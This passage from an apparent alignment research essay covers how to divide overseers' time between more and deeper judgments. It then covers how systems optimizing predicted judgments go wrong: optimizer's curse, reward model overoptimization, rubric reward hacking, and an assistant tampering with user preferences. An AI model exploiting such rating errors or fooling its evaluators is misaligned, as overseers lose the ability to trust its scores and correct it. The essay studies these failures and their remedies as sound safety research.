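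With the same recipe, a model with 35 billion parameters reached 85.6% accuracy over all runs, slightly worse than the small model. Since the larger model started at 82.2%, its retained gain was only 45%. That ratio makes the larger model look much worse, although the two are almost equally accurate.

The judge's price matters because a modest training run needs about 51,200 verdicts. These would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

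### What carries over to human evaluators

The studies of AI judges provide much more evidence about reasoning than about missing facts, because the thinking judges spent longer on the same text and couldn't look anything up. A human overseer with two hours spends most of them on research. The guesstimation participants, for instance, gained mostly from finding facts, and a model can't reproduce an archive search by quickly reading a transcript. The gap between a human overseer's slow verdicts and a fast model's copy of them may therefore be wider than the gap between an AI judge's slow and fast modes. The forecasters who predicted Elizabeth Van Nostrand's conclusions so well could search for sources, as she did.

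The studies by Wu, Jayarao and Yu also used the same model for the slow and fast modes. The slow mode drew on the same knowledge as the fast mode, and there was no reason for their goals to differ. A human overseer has knowledge and priorities that the predictor must first learn from labels. OS-Shepherd-9B is a closer comparison because it learned from larger models, but those models applied a rule that the researchers had written.

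A fast model trained on human judgments should also average out noise, and this may help more with people than with AI judges, because overseers get tired, skip a source or misread a date, and different overseers make these mistakes on different cases.

The results on gradually removing steps are harder to apply. Tsilivis and colleagues had every intermediate remainder, but an overseer who records only "reliable" or "unreliable" provides just a final answer, and the small transformers failed when trained on final answers alone. Pretrained models start with much more knowledge, so answer-only labels may work better for them. Even so, a model trained on such labels can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues found that training a reward model on verdicts alone reduced the share of human reasons it recovered.

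The notes on reasoning and searches that Evans and colleagues proposed collecting could supply some of the steps. The predictor could train first on the full notes and later on shorter versions. But people don't write down everything they think, and some of what they write will be a neat explanation they made up afterwards.

The number of labels is a smaller obstacle than it seems for the more modest of these methods. Yu and colleagues trained their fast judge on at most 19,672 comparisons. At two hours each, that many comparisons would take about 39,000 hours, or 197 days of the 200-hour daily budget.

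## Dividing a fixed budget between more judgments and deeper ones

If overseers spent ten minutes instead of two hours on each of the 19,672 comparisons, they could finish in about 16 days. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how accurate the ten-minute judgments are and how much the predictor improves with more cases.

### A simple budget model

Let *B* be the budget in hours and *c*(*d*) the time that one judgment takes at depth *d*. The budget pays for

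$$n = \frac{B}{c(d)}$$

judgments and so determines the sampling rate. The predictor's squared error, compared with what the overseer would conclude given unlimited time, is then roughly

$$b(d)^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

Here *b*(*d*) is the systematic error of judgments at depth *d*, which remains after averaging many of them. Reviewers with ten minutes can't check sources, so they will tend to overrate a lecture that sounds confident, and a predictor that learns from a million of their ratings will overrate it too. The constant *v* covers errors that differ from case to case, such as one reviewer's bad day or a sample that happens to contain few chemistry lectures. These errors average out, so more judgments shrink *v*/*n* toward zero, but *b*² falls only if the judgments get deeper.

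In this invented example, ratings run from 0 to 1. The typical systematic error is 0.1 for 10-minute judgments, 0.05 for one-hour judgments and 0.02 for eight-hour judgments, so *b*² is 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0004. *v* is 1 at every depth. Each cell shows the number of judgments and the resulting squared error.

| Budget | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 600: 0.0117 | 100: 0.0125 | 12.5: 0.0804 |
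| 1,000 hours | 6,000: 0.0102 | 1,000: 0.0035 | 125: 0.0084 |
| 10,000 hours | 60,000: 0.0100 | 10,000: 0.0026 | 1,250: 0.0012 |

Ten-minute judgments are best with a budget of 100 hours, one-hour judgments with 1,000 hours, and eight-hour judgments with 10,000. Spending a hundred times as many hours on 10-minute judgments lowers their error by only 14%, because nearly all of that error is systematic.

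Moving from a cheaper depth 1 to a dearer depth 2 pays off once the budget exceeds

$$B^* = \frac{v\,(c_2 - c_1)}{b_1^2 - b_2^2}$$

which is 111 hours for the step from 10 minutes to one hour and 3,333 hours for the step from one hour to eight. With 200 hours a day, the 10-minute judgments would be best for about half a day, and the eight-hour ones after 17 days.

That assumes old judgments stay useful. If the system changes so fast that a judgment no longer helps after a week, the usable budget stays at 1,400 hours however long the system runs, and one-hour judgments remain the best choice.

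Depth can also vary continuously. In the example, *b*² roughly halves each time the depth doubles, so it is about *a*/*c* with *a* = 0.0025. The best depth is then

$$c^* = \sqrt{\frac{aB}{v}}$$

or about 1.6 hours for a budget of 1,000 hours. A budget four times as large should pay for twice as many judgments, each twice as deep. A depth that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction raises the squared error by 25%, and one that is wrong by a factor of four roughly doubles it.

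### How the assumptions affect the answer

The budget counts only people's time, which is reasonable because computing costs little by comparison. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts human annotation at $0.50 to $1 per example and the computing cost of training on that example at less than a thousandth of that.

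The value of *v* matters much more. For a linear predictor, *v* is the number of unknown weights times the variance of the label noise, so 25 weights and a noise standard deviation of 0.2 give a *v* of 1. Pretraining gives a language model most of what it needs, which is like having fewer unknown weights. If *v* were 0.1, the switching points would fall to 11 and 333 hours, and eight-hour judgments would be best from the second day. This supports Shlegeris's case for fewer, more expensive labels.

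Deeper judgments are probably also less noisy, but the example uses the same *v* for both lengths. If *v* were 0.5 for one-hour judgments and still 1 for 10-minute ones, the switch to one-hour judgments would come at a budget of 44 hours instead of 111.

The example also assumes that the predictor copies deep judgments as well as shallow ones. If it kept only half of the reduction in squared systematic error that a deeper judgment brings, both switching points would double, to 222 and 6,667 hours. A predictor that keeps little of this reduction is therefore a reason to collect shallower judgments.

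The systematic error *b* isn't known in advance, and measuring it takes deeper judgments than the ones being tested. A developer could spend a day's budget of 200 hours on eight-hour evaluations of 25 lectures that already have one-hour ratings. But if each rating has a typical noise of 0.2, the average difference between the two sets of ratings is uncertain by about 0.06, so this test could easily miss a systematic error of 0.05. The systematic error of the deepest judgments can't be measured, because there are no deeper ones to compare them with.

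### Buying some of each

A developer doesn't have to choose a single depth. The predictor could learn the general pattern from shallow judgments and then a correction from a few deep ones. In another invented calculation, 1,000 hours pay for 3,000 ten-minute judgments and 62 eight-hour ones. Suppose the correction is simple, such as marking down lectures that name no sources, and has a *v* of only 0.1. The squared error is then

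$$0.0004 + \frac{1}{3{,}000} + \frac{0.1}{62} \approx 0.0023$$

compared with 0.0035 for the best single depth. If the correction were as hard to learn as the ratings themselves, with a *v* of 1, the error would be about 0.017, nearly five times that of the best single depth. Mixing pays if the shallow judgments are wrong in a way that a few examples can teach.

Mallen and Belrose ran the experiment closest to this calculation. They priced a correct label at $1 and a cheap one at $0.10, in fictitious dollars. If $1 stands for a two-hour judgment, $0.10 stands for 12 minutes. A very small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, produced the cheap labels. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, covering subjects such as science and social situations. On average across five of these tasks,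 the best way to divide the budget between cheap and correct labels depended on its size.

| Budget | Best use | In two-hour judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $64 (quantity-dominant) | Only cheap labels | Up to 128 hours |
| $256 to $512 (mixed) | Many cheap labels and some correct ones | 512 to 1,024 hours |
| $1,024 or more (quality-dominant) | Only correct labels | 2,048 hours or more |

With a very small budget, the model hadn't yet learned all it could from cheap labels, so spending each dollar on ten of them helped most. In the middle range, it had learned nearly all it could from cheap labels, and adding correct ones helped further. With a large budget, in the quality-dominant range, correct labels alone were enough. At 200 hours a day, the overseers would reach that range in about ten days.

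Mallen and Belrose also compared ways of using the labels. The table shows accuracy averaged over three tasks and the share of cheap labels in the best mix.

| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on cheap labels, then correct ones | 60% (all) | 70% (all) | 77% (90%) | 82% (30%) | 87% (none) |
| Same, with two solved examples in the prompt | 63% (all) | 75% (all) | 77% (90%) | 84% (30%) | 88% (none) |
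| Same as first row, with correct labels for the most doubtful cases | 60% (all) | 70% (all) | 79% (90%) | 82% (90%) | 87% (none) |
| Same as first row, with an added reward for confident answers | 59% (all) | 69% (all) | 76% (90%) | 82% (90%) | 86% (none) |
| Solved examples in the prompt, no training | 58% (all) | 58% (all) | 58% (all) | 58% (all) | 58% (all) |

The shares count labels rather than money. At $257, cheap labels were 90% of the total but took only about half of the spending. The boundaries between the ranges are also blurry, since on these three tasks the best mix at $1,025 still included some cheap labels. Most of the accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better than another. The clearest gain came from putting two solved examples in the prompt, which raised accuracy by 5 points at $65. Cheap labels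 were good enough for these examples, which mainly showed the model what the task was.

The doubtful-case method, a form of uncertainty sampling, led only at $257, the low end of the mixed range. It also makes the developer wait for correct labels between the two training stages, which would matter for judgments that take hours. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses the same idea to build a labeled dataset with few errors. It takes an AI model's label where the model is confident and an expert's label elsewhere.

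Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On the MMLU exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they did bring out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini learned so much from ten correct labels that Mallen and Belrose never found a budget at which cheap labels helped it. They call the GPT-4o-mini result weak evidence, because OpenAI's training service may differ from theirs and the model's earlier further training may have made exam questions easy for it. The result still fits the budget model, in which a lower *v* moves every switching point down.

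The experiment is less informative about people. The small model that made the cheap labels was trained on 8,000 correct answers. Those would have cost $8,000, almost as much as the largest budget, but they didn't count toward it. Hurried people also make different mistakes from small language models. A reviewer with 12 minutes may overrate every fluent speaker, a bias that a predictor could easily learn. The expensive labels were always correct, whereas a two-hour verdict on a lecture can be wrong. When Mallen and Belrose used a better model, Qwen-1.5 4B, for the cheap labels, mixing the two kinds of label mattered less because the cheap labels did well alone.

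### Experts, crowds and scribbles

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, tested this trade-off at Google by training two small Gemini models to recognize unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. One version of each model learned from about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, and another from expert labels, about 400 for an easier task and 250 for a harder one. The table shows how well the larger model (3.25 billion parameters) agreed with experts, measured by kappa.

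| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Model trained on expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Crowdworkers themselves | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |

A few hundred expert labels worked much better than 100,000 crowd labels. The retained gain over the model trained on crowd labels was 44% on the easier task and 27% on the harder one. But the model trained on expert labels agreed with experts only about as well as the crowdworkers did, and further rounds of expert labels no longer helped. The smaller, 1.8-billion-parameter model gained nothing from the expert labels (0.25 against 0.24 on the easier task and 0.13 either way on the harder one).

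The experts' examples differed from the crowd's in how they were chosen as well as in label quality. Krause and Chang sent experts the most confusing cases, which they found by looking for similar advertisements that an earlier model had labeled differently. About 40% of the resulting examples were violations, compared with about 5% of the crowd's. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of expert judgment from the benefit of better-chosen cases. In Krause and Chang's work, experts needed to agree with one another at a kappa above 0.8 before their labels reliably beat the crowd's.

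Rough labels can outperform careful ones by a wide margin on the same budget if their mistakes are small or easy to fix. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) trained models to mark which parts of a street photograph are road, car, pedestrian and so on. Tracing every outline took an hour and a half per image, while a quick scribble on each object took about two minutes. With a budget of 109 hours, the scribbles outperformed the careful outlines by 18.5%. They also did about as well as 4,463 hours of outlines, since 109 hours were enough to scribble on nearly every image in the training set. This result may not carry over to quick ratings of a lecture, which can be plainly wrong, because a scribble on a car is almost never wrong, only incomplete, and a model can learn the shape of a car from other data.

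*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found a similar advantage for breadth in training search systems. With a fixed number of labels, marking one relevant passage for each of many queries worked better than marking several for each of a few.

### How exact the split has to be

A rough split of the budget often does nearly as well as the best one. The evidence comes from a related decision, how to divide a labeling budget between demonstrations (example answers) and preference labels (records of which of two answers is better). Models usually train on the demonstrations first.

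Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, compared ways of splitting a fixed budget between demonstrations and preference labels in more than 1,000 training runs. Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the budget grew beyond that, the best split included a larger share of preference labels, though dropping demonstrations entirely hurt performance on mathematics. Putting less than 10% of the budget into demonstrations fixed this and raised scores on mathematical and similar tests by 15–20%.

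Wang and colleagues found that on most of their tasks, 55–75% of the possible range of splits came within 10% of the best performance. This range usually widened for larger models, though some of the widening may be an artifact, since 10% of a higher score is a larger margin. A good range for a small model was also mostly good for a larger one, so a developer can use the small model to look for it with less compute. They tested only five splits in most experiments, so the measured ranges are coarse.

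Raghavendra and colleagues found that a bad split can waste a lot of data. On three of their four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. Both findings can be true because performance rises slowly with more data. A split that performs 10% worse than the best may look close to it, but making up the difference could take several times as many labels. At two hours per label, that could be a few months of work.

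### Detailed scores or one overall score

An overseer can also make a judgment deeper by reporting more of it. Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, study a choice between a detailed label, which scores an answer on *K* criteria, such as factuality, clarity and safety, and a cheap overall score. The overall score is a weighted average of the criteria, and the predictor doesn't know the weights. Its task is to predict all *K* scores. Whether the cheap label is worth buying depends on

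$$\lambda = \frac{c_F\,\sigma_F^2\,\lVert w\rVert^2}{c_C\,\sigma_C^2}$$

where $c_F$ and $c_C$ are the costs of a detailed and an overall label, $\sigma_F^2$ and $\sigma_C^2$ are the variances of their noise, and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. If *d* features describe each case, overall scores belong in the best mix only if

$$\lambda > \frac{dK}{d-K+1}$$

With five equally weighted criteria, 20 features and equal noise, the sum of squared weights is 0.2 and the threshold is 6.25. Overall labels are then the better use of the budget only if a detailed label takes more than 31 times as long as an overall one. If the detailed evaluation takes two hours, the overall score must take less than four minutes. If the weights were known, the threshold would be *K* = 5, and the overall score could take just under five minutes.

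In this example, even an unlimited number of overall scores would lower the predictor's squared error by at most 16%, because they measure only one combination of the five criteria and not how the criteria differ. For instance, a lecture's overall rating doesn't show whether it lost marks for accuracy or for dullness.

The theory assumes a linear relationship between features and scores, and Xu and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data. They also assume that overall scores have no systematic error, which biases the comparison toward quick judgments. But an overseer who needs only the overall rating has no reason to collect detailed scores, unless they help the predictor learn in some other way, as written explanations seem to.

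### Asking twice about the same case

Overseers could also use their hours to get a second and third opinion on each case. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that this is wasteful for finding the more accurate of two classifiers, which here are models that sort cases into two categories, such as reliable and unreliable lectures. One label on each of 3,000 cases identifies the better classifier more often than three labels on each of 1,000.

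A rough calculation shows why. If each label is right with probability *q*, wrong labels blur the measured gap between the classifiers, shrinking it by a factor of 2*q* − 1. Replacing each label with the majority of three makes the measured gap larger by a factor of

$$1 + 2q(1-q)$$

which is at most 1.5, and about 1.3 when labels are right 80% of the time. Labeling three times as many cases makes the comparison more precise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so the extra cases always win. The full proof covers any number of repeated labels, but only for large enough budgets. Dorner and Hardt believe that the result holds for small ones too, and a numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception.

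They list situations where the advice may fail. A developer who wants to know a classifier's exact error rate, not just which classifier is better, may need cleaner labels. Finding new cases may be expensive. And the labels may be wrong more often on cases that the better classifier gets right, for example because the worse one has learned the labelers' mistakes. This last problem is a concern when comparing a predictor trained on ten-minute judgments with one trained on two-hour judgments. If ten-minute labelers grade the comparison, they will favor the predictor that shares their errors.

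The theorem applies to testing finished classifiers, not to training them. In testing, wrong labels only add noise to a single number, but in training, a neural network can memorize them. The theorem also assumes that each labeler is more likely to be right than wrong on every case, whereas hurried reviewers may share a mistake. Collecting more of their labels per case then doesn't reduce *b*².

Under the budget model, neither more cases nor more judgments per case is clearly better for training. If all of *v* comes from label noise, asking three people about each case cuts both the noise variance and the number of cases to a third, so *v*/*n* stays the same. If some of *v* comes from having seen too few kinds of lecture, new cases are better.

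Experimental results also conflict. Dorner and Hardt cite Sheng and colleagues (2008), who found that repeated labels worked better than new cases for some decision trees when the labels were very noisy. They also cite Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), who found that new cases worked better for language models with realistic amounts of noise.

Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found that neural networks can benefit a lot from repeated labels. In their first example, a network learned to predict which of two poker hands was more likely to win, given the first three shared cards. Each label came from dealing the last two cards at random and seeing who won. In one case they give, the better hand wins 67% of the time, so a single deal gives the wrong label about a third of the time. Networks trained on single deals improved faster at first but peaked lower than those trained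 on several deals per hand. Too many deals per hand slowed learning badly.

Bertram and colleagues then added wrong labels to images of handwritten digits. Getting repeated labels for the same image helped more as the labels got noisier, and with very noisy labels, a network trained on only one label per image failed to learn at all. They suggest starting with few repeats and adding more as training goes on, which resembles moving from shallow to deep judgments as a budget grows.

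A two-hour judgment is probably much less noisy than the result of a single poker deal, so a second opinion on every case would often be wasted. It makes more sense to collect second opinions on a small share of cases, to find out how often careful overseers disagree.

### When more examples stop helping

If the *v*/*n* term is already small, the predictor will hardly improve with more judgments of the same depth. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found this with two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. One wrote a short rubric for each pair of answers, and the other, the judge, used it to choose the better answer. The two models' average accuracy on three benchmarks was 85.6% with 1,000 training examples for the rubric writer and 86.0% with 12,000. The judge improved noticeably between 1,000 and 3,000 examples and then stayed level up to 20,000.

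At two hours each, 3,000 examples would take 6,000 hours, or 30 days at 200 hours a day, while 20,000 would take 200 days. The extra 170 days would have brought almost no improvement. But the small models learned from rubrics and explanations written by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. People may be less consistent than one AI model, so a predictor might need more examples to learn from them.

Model size may also have contributed to the plateau, so a larger predictor could still learn more from the same labels. When Liu and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model with the same 3,000 examples for the rubric writer, average accuracy rose from 85.8% to 87.6%, a bigger gain than the 8-billion-parameter model got from 11,000 extra examples. A developer whose predictor has stopped improving should therefore try a larger model as well as deeper judgments, since either model size or the depth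 of the judgments could be limiting accuracy.

Human comparisons show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 290,000 carefully selected comparisons, 1.8% of the available pool. This model already beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked for about nine months, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each comparison. These judgments are shallow by the standards of the running example, and 290,000 is still far more than an overseer could produce at two hours each.

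Alignment researchers disagree about how far the amount of human data needed could fall. Those who expect to need little point out that larger models learn more from each example, and that data quality may matter only in the last rounds of training. A capable enough model would already understand an instruction such as "do what the overseer intends," and might need only a few examples to recognize it as its goal. On this view, a few hundred hours of human feedback could be enough.

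Others doubt that the number will fall so far. Reinforcement learning gets very little information from each reward, and systems that started from scratch needed tens or hundreds of millions of attempts to master simple video games. More capable systems will also take on more specialized tasks, each of which may need its own judgments. A model that learns how its evaluators work so that it needs less of their data may use that knowledge to fool them. Two models can also match every label equally well and still behave differently on new cases, a problem that neither more nor deeper judgments solve by themselves.

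The number of judgments needed affects how developers should organize the work. If a few hundred are enough, a large group could discuss each one, and the public could take part. If hundreds of thousands are necessary, developers will have to hire many evaluators, train them and catch the careless or dishonest ones. Some researchers think developers would be willing to spend 1% or more of their training costs on alignment data. For a $1 billion training run, 1% is $10 million, which pays for 50,000 two-hour judgments at $100 an hour.

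## What happens when a system acts on predicted judgments

Developers usually measure a predictor's accuracy on a random sample of cases. But a system that acts on the predictor's scores takes the highest-scoring of many possible actions, and that action is more likely than the others to be overrated. This error adds to any that arose when the predictor learned to imitate the overseer.

### The overrated winner

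Suppose the system chooses among 1,000 actions, and the overseer would rate every one of them 0.5 after careful thought. The predictor's scores contain independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the system picked an action at random, its score would be right on average. But the highest of the 1,000 scores averages about 0.82, so the predictor overrates the winner by about 0.32. With 10 actions the figure is about 0.15, and with a million it is 0.49. For *n* actions and a standard deviation of σ, the average overrating never exceeds

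$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

which grows very slowly.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes an illustration from a 2006 article by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options have the same value, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the option with the highest estimate looks 0.85 better than it is, on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the article's other simulations and confirmed that the overrating shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. If 999 of the actions deserved a 0 and one deserved a 1, the good one would win every time and its score would be right on average.

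The system loses nothing in the first example, because every action is equally good. It can lose if it also has a safe option whose value the predictor knows, such as doing nothing, which is certain to be rated 0.7. With 10 actions, the predictor scores at least one above 0.7 only about 21% of the time, so the system usually does nothing. With 1,000 actions, the predictor practically always scores at least one above 0.7, so the system gives up a rating of 0.7 for an action worth 0.5.

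A predictor that knew the actions were equally good would score them all 0.5, and the problem would disappear. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the correction for the more usual case where the true ratings vary too. If the true rating *X* and the error *Z* are independent and normally distributed, the error averages zero, and μ is the average true rating, then an action with score *s* has an expected true rating of

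$$\mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the actions' true values and the prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, half of any predicted advantage is real. The highest-scoring of 1,000 actions scores about 0.46 above average but is only about 0.23 better than average. Halving the predicted advantage doesn't change which of these actions ranks first, but it stops the system from giving up a safe option because of an inflated score.

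### When more choice makes things worse

With errors like these, extra options help less than the scores suggest, but they never lower the expected true rating of the chosen option. Extra options do harm when large errors are concentrated in particular kinds of action. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces one of three answers.

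| Answer | How often the model produces it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the model's ordinary output, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88, which would look excellent in a test. If the system draws several answers and uses the one with the highest score, average quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, because B is rarely chosen. It then falls to 0.81 with 10 draws and 0.74 with 19. With 100 draws it is 0.47, because C appears in 87% of the batches and is always chosen when it does.

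The harm from optimizing against predicted judgments depends on how the prediction errors relate to the behavior that optimization favors, so the size of the average error doesn't reveal it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a predictor whose scores are all too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

### Measurements on learned reward models

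In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the true score changes when language models are optimized against a predicted score. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons from the large one, then optimized language models against the small models in two ways. Best-of-*n* draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the true score, given by the large reward model, rose, peaked and fell while the small model's score kept climbing.

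They measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. KL divergence is a measure of how far the optimized model's output has moved from the original's. The true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where α sets the early gain and β how quickly it reverses. Under the first formula, the score peaks at *d* = α/2β and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with *n* up to 60,000.

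More training data raised the true score and reduced the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Collecting 2,000 comparisons at two hours each would use the full 200-hour daily budget for 20 days.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model with normally distributed rewards. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest achievable gain grows roughly like

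$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

They tested the role of *M* using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used up to 8,192 candidate answers per question. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57% for a straight line. A curve based on log *M* fitted almost as well. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

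In its simplest form, this rule implies that increasing the number of labels from 3,650 to 36,500, a full year's supply in the running example, raises the achievable gain by only about 13%. The amount of optimization a predictor can withstand also grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. A developer who wants to optimize much harder may therefore gain more from improving the judgments than from collecting more, though Aouad and colleagues didn't test human labels or vary depth.

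Recent training often uses an AI judge to check answers against a written rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three more capable models served as the reference. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge gave credit wrongly in 10% of its medical verdicts and 20% of its science verdicts.

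Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Typical errors were crediting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or never stated the required point.

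Even with the strong judge, training made the answers more complete but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. The panel's judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but judges without a rubric preferred the untrained one. Similarly, if an overseer's notes list only what a good lecture should contain, a system could satisfy every point with lectures that the overseer would rate as worse, even if the predictor applied the notes perfectly.

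*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same divergence on medical questions unlike those used in training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, also graded the answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge would not make one score fall while the other rose.

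### Does an approval-directed agent fail gracefully?

In his essay on approval-directed agents, Christiano predicts milder failures than these. A system with slightly wrong goals may work against its users and hide the problem, but he argues that a slightly misspecified approval-directed agent probably won't be actively malicious. In his example, an apathetic overseer rates proposed actions superficially, so the agent behaves half-heartedly. The overseer soon notices, unless they have approved of actions that conceal the mistake.

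The example with 1,000 equally good actions supports his view. The predictor misjudges the action it ranks highest, but that action is as good as any of the others. When a safe option is also available, the system loses 0.2, and it has no incentive to hide the loss.

But suppose the predictor gives 0.9 to one of the 1,000 actions that does serious harm and deserves a 0. A system that picked at random would take that action once in 1,000 decisions, but one that takes the highest-scoring action would take it about 97% of the time, even though the mistake adds less than 0.001 to the predictor's average error. The apathetic overseer is fairly harmless because its errors are spread over all the actions, whereas a single large error can determine almost every choice. A random sample of 100 decisions would reveal the harmful action on the first day, but the system would already have taken it many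 times.

Christiano saw part of this problem. An overseer may rate an action highly because they don't understand it, and an agent that maximizes approval might find that action. He suggests making the agent's internal steps follow approval as well. The agent would then perform a calculation because the overseer would approve of it, and would not try to exploit errors in the ratings because the overseer would disapprove. He accepts that the idea stops making sense for the lowest-level steps, such as moving data between registers.

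In the worked case, however, no step is meant to exploit an error. The system scores the actions and takes the one with the highest score, and an overseer might well approve of both steps. Internal approval helps here only if the overseer knows about the optimizer's curse and approves of a different procedure, such as comparing 10 actions instead of 1,000 or scoring the winner a second time. A second score with an independent error would average 0.5 and reveal the overrating, but a copy of the same predictor would again give the harmful action 0.9.

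The argument is stronger against an agent that plans how to fool its predictor, a case the worked example leaves out. But a developer would have to build an agent whose internal steps actually follow approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that scored well, even if it did so because the predictor was wrong.

### Fresh judgments and weaker optimization

One remedy is to collect new deliberated judgments on the system's current actions. The random draw already does this, because it samples from the actions the system chose. In the worked case, the overseers would rate the winners 0.5 on average, against predicted scores of 0.82, and one day's 100 ratings would make the gap obvious.

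Closing the gap takes longer. If each fresh judgment corrected the predictor only on the chosen action, the system would choose the runner-up next, which the predictor overrates by nearly 0.3. After 100 such corrections, the predictor would still overrate the next chosen action by about 0.13. Fresh judgments close the gap much faster if the predictor learns what its overrated actions have in common.

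Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this on a small language model, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. In each of four rounds, the larger model labeled new answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a new small reward model on these labels and used it to optimize the language model again. With only one round, heavy optimization pushed the true score, given by the larger model, below zero, but after four rounds the score stayed positive under equally heavy optimization.

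Training on the labels from all rounds worked best, but the gains leveled off after three rounds and some overoptimization always remained. Restarting each round from the original language model was safest. Models that continued from the latest version instead did not recover once they had overoptimized. If each human judgment takes two hours, four rounds of 1,000 labels would take 40 days.

A developer can also limit how hard the system optimizes. Gao and colleagues tried penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point, but this had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop without an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point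 where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end.

Quantilization limits optimization by picking at random from the best-scoring share of ordinary actions instead of taking the top one. In the example with the harmful action, a system that picks from the top 10% would take it 1% of the time instead of 97%. Quantilization also lowers performance. If the true ratings and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average real advantage of the chosen action falls from 0.23 to 0.12.

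Yang and colleagues instead made the reward harder to exploit. At each training step they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria, so a trick that satisfied one criterion did not always raise the reward. On science questions, the largest model's score from the stronger judge fell 18 points from its peak with 30% ignored and 16 points with 50% ignored, compared with 21.5 points without the method. The peak was only slightly higher, so the method mostly slowed the decline.

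### Rating a different action from the one taken

Fresh judgments help only if the overseer's ratings are genuine. A personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction might learn to change the user's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove the reward for this kind of tampering.

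Ordinary reinforcement learning rates the action the agent takes. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first, the overseer rates the second, and training uses the rating to make the second action more or less likely.

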